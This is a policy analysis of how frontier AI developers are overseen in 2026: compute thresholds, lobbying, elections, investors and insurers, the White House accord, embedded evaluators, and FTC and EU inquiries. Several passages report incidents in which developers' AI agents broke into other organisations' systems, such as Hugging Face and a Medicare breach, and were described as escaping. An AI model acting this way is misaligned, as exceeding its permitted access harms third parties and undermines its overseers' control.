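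Spending on R&D compute is the best of the three size triggers for companies that intend to lead. It covers failed training runs and unreleased models, and a regulator can check a developer's figure against its suppliers' bills. A threshold of $100 million a year would have covered MiniMax and Z.ai, while one of $1 billion would have missed both. Companies would argue about what counts as R&D, because research can be mixed with everyday internal use, as it is at Anthropic. But the threshold wouldn't need to change each time someone found a more efficient way to train models.

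None of the size triggers reliably covers cheap follower models, so the EU's power of designation is valuable. The Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below 10²⁵ FLOP based on its capabilities or number of users. But somebody has to test the model first, and tests of dangerous abilities often give ambiguous results.

### Lobbying and elections

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Their filings show $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. The total is about $5.8 million, less than the $7.5 million in the headline, because the companies use different accounting methods. Either total is small for this industry, since Anthropic spent less on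 lobbying that quarter than it spends on half an hour of computing.

The wider AI lobby is much larger. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) reported that six companies, including Alphabet and Meta, employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Those lobbyists also work on tax, privacy and other matters.

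Lobbying totals don't show what a company asked for. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that companies were trying to stop tougher regulation and to influence rules on data centres and model releases. OpenAI's third-quarter filing also lists safety oversight and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. Such protection could help developers coordinate on safety.

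The industry's largest political groups disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, has $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, which wants more oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

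Both groups claimed success in November. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so the totals aren't a fair comparison of influence. The groups fought directly over Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won his seat with Public First's help.

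Companies have also taken different sides on particular bills. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill by Wiener, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year, and the governor signed it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after cutting its largest fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

Two attempts in Congress to override all the state laws failed in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). An attempt through the yearly defence bill failed later that year. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that the industry wasted political influence by asking for a ban without offering a serious national law in return.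 Opposition from companies and the groups they fund has probably helped to weaken or stop some state laws, but it hasn't prevented states from regulating.

High costs have also provoked opposition to the industry. In November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In August the governor of Texas, who had welcomed data centres, froze new connections to the electricity grid after requests passed five times the grid's record peak demand. These measures could slow a developer's expansion, but most concern electricity, water and land, and they don't give anyone a right to inspect a model.

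### Governments and suppliers with a stake in AI

A government may hesitate to restrain companies that its economy depends on. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated in September 2025 that AI-related shares had produced 75% of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, since ChatGPT's launch. Infobae reports that Nvidia's market value has grown from $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 to about $6 trillion. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on computer equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates AI's contribution, because it includes other computing and doesn't subtract imported equipment.

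These measures show that a fall in AI shares would hurt, but they don't show that governments have held back for that reason. The Trump administration has opposed binding safety rules, but that could equally reflect its general dislike of regulation. It also restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, which is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, though stopping one company's models for a few weeks puts far less of the stock market at risk than making every leading developer pause.

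The cloud companies would be well placed to watch developers, since they can see how much computing each one uses. But many own shares in their customers, and a supplier that reported a customer such as Anthropic could lose sales and reduce the value of its own investment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024. O'Brien (2024), in *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*, reported that the FTC was concerned about competition rather than safety.

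Cloud companies with their own models also have the opposite incentive. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers could favour competing products, according to NDTV Profit, and a supplier with the power to report a rival might use it unfairly. Evidence from 2026 also suggests that suppliers have not been effective at oversight. Developers' own reviews, a victim and a testing company revealed that year's main break-ins, and no cloud supplier is known to have revealed any of them.

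### Fear of losing to China

Opponents of regulation often argue that it would let China overtake the United States. When Leading the Future began its campaign against Bores in 2025, it said state laws like RAISE would "open the door for China to win" (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But that fear is hard to reconcile with the cost of complying, since the act mainly requires companies to publish plans and report incidents, which costs very little compared with a $160 million training run. The argument is much stronger against a long pause that applied only to American companies.

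Fear of China can also lead to more regulation of computing. Crowell & Moring expected that Congress might restrict AI chip exports before the end of 2026. Such rules give a government more control over which foreign companies can build frontier models, but not over what American developers do with their own models.

### Investors, lenders and insurers as overseers

The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale disclosed information that no safety law had produced. It gave the amount of computing that went to customers and to everything else, the share of revenue that came from customers who broke Anthropic's rules, and the amount the company had promised to pay suppliers. Buyers can sue over important false statements in a prospectus, so these figures are more reliable than the leaks about OpenAI.

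US securities law requires a company to tell investors what affects their money, but does not require it to disclose everything the public might want to know, such as Anthropic's total spending on safety research. Anthropic blacked out the total of its computing commitments in its first public filing, according to IBTimes UK, and published the figure only in an amendment a week later. The prospectus describes training runs as costing "many millions of dollars", which is vague for a company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing.

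Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, it also has to report serious hacking incidents within four business days of deciding that they matter to investors. But that rule covers attacks on the company's own systems, so it might not apply if one of its agents broke into someone else's computer.

Disclosure also works only if investors act on it. Despite Anthropic's warnings about its own models, investors asked for far more shares than were on sale. They may have thought the danger was small, or expected other people to bear the harm.

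Lenders have more direct power, because they can set conditions and demand repayment if a borrower breaks them. A loan agreement could require outside safety tests, much as many banks have since 2003 followed the Equator Principles, which require environmental and social checks before they finance large projects. But a lender mainly wants regular payments, so its terms may make a pause harder. Broadcom's guarantee also gives some of Anthropic's lenders less reason to watch the company closely.

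Insurers could refuse to cover a developer that failed an inspection. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from some policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it. Insurance against ordinary failures by customers' AI agents seems more likely to develop, since those losses are smaller and more frequent.

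Shareholders can sue a company's directors after a disaster. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed Boeing shareholders to proceed with a suit against the company's directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety before two crashes that killed 346 people. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case. Anthropic is also a Delaware company, so its directors have a reason to make sure they receive safety reports and respond to them. But the Boeing settlement went to the company rather than to the victims' families, and the suit came only after the deaths.

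### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check that the monitoring worked, and an independent committee of the board would receive the results.

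The administration met the companies again on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

Under the US AI accord, each company will choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. An auditor that depends on its client for future work has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but after the Enron scandal the United States created a public body to inspect them and punish bad work. The accord has no equivalent, and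 it doesn't say what happens to a company that ignores its auditor.

Embedded evaluators would be outsiders who work inside a developer and watch it make decisions. Anthropic has committed to having them, and Altman has promised that OpenAI will do the same. This could fix one problem with earlier reviews, in which OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only seven days of the Hugging Face incident. But if a developer can end the arrangement, evaluators may be reluctant to publish anything very damaging.

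High costs make this kind of oversight easy to afford. Ten evaluators at each of the six companies, at $1 million per evaluator a year, would cost $60 million a year. Anthropic alone spent that much on computing about every 14 hours in the third quarter. Finding enough qualified people would be harder than paying them, because developers compete for the same researchers.

### The FTC and the European Union

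The FTC subpoenaed documents from Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026 on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry concerns possible breaches of consumer protection law. That law suits cases where a company misled its customers about safety, but Hugging Face was the victim of OpenAI's agents, not a misled customer. The agency's chairman also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as more concerned with American leadership than with regulation. Eight state attorneys general filed their own consumer protection suit against OpenAI the day before the subpoenas were reported.

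The European Union has stronger formal powers. Its AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, gained the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce the AI Act's rules for them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe.

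Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The EU knew which companies to watch and had the legal power to question them, yet it still found out late, which is strong evidence against the view that high costs make oversight easy.

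Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December. Officially, the Commission has only asked for information. The companies could argue that the AI Act exempts research and that their models were still in testing. A Commission official counters, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree, and a court may have to decide.

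The maximum fine depends heavily on timing because it is based on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.6 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 could be at most about $140 million, or a little more than a day of its recent spending on computing. If its revenue reaches $53 billion in 2026, as New Street Research expects, the limit in 2027 would rise to about $1.6 billion, or 15 days of that spending. Anthropic has enough cash to pay either amount. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market, which could cost a developer much more than the fine.

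### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They can then hold hearings and demand documents without the president's agreement. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after recording it internally.

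Passing laws will be harder. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that Democrats have too few votes to end a filibuster, which takes 60 of the 100 senators, or to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers. The election also leaves in place the administration's voluntary system for reviewing models before release.

Bills with Republican support have the best chance of passing. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican introduced in June, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems.

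Shortly before the election, Evan Swarztrauber, a former adviser to a Republican communications regulator, predicted that losing the Senate could push Republicans towards tougher AI bills. They did lose it, but they may blame the loss on other issues. Until Congress passes such a bill, the federal government can question developers far more easily than it can make them stop, and states will keep setting most of the binding safety rules.
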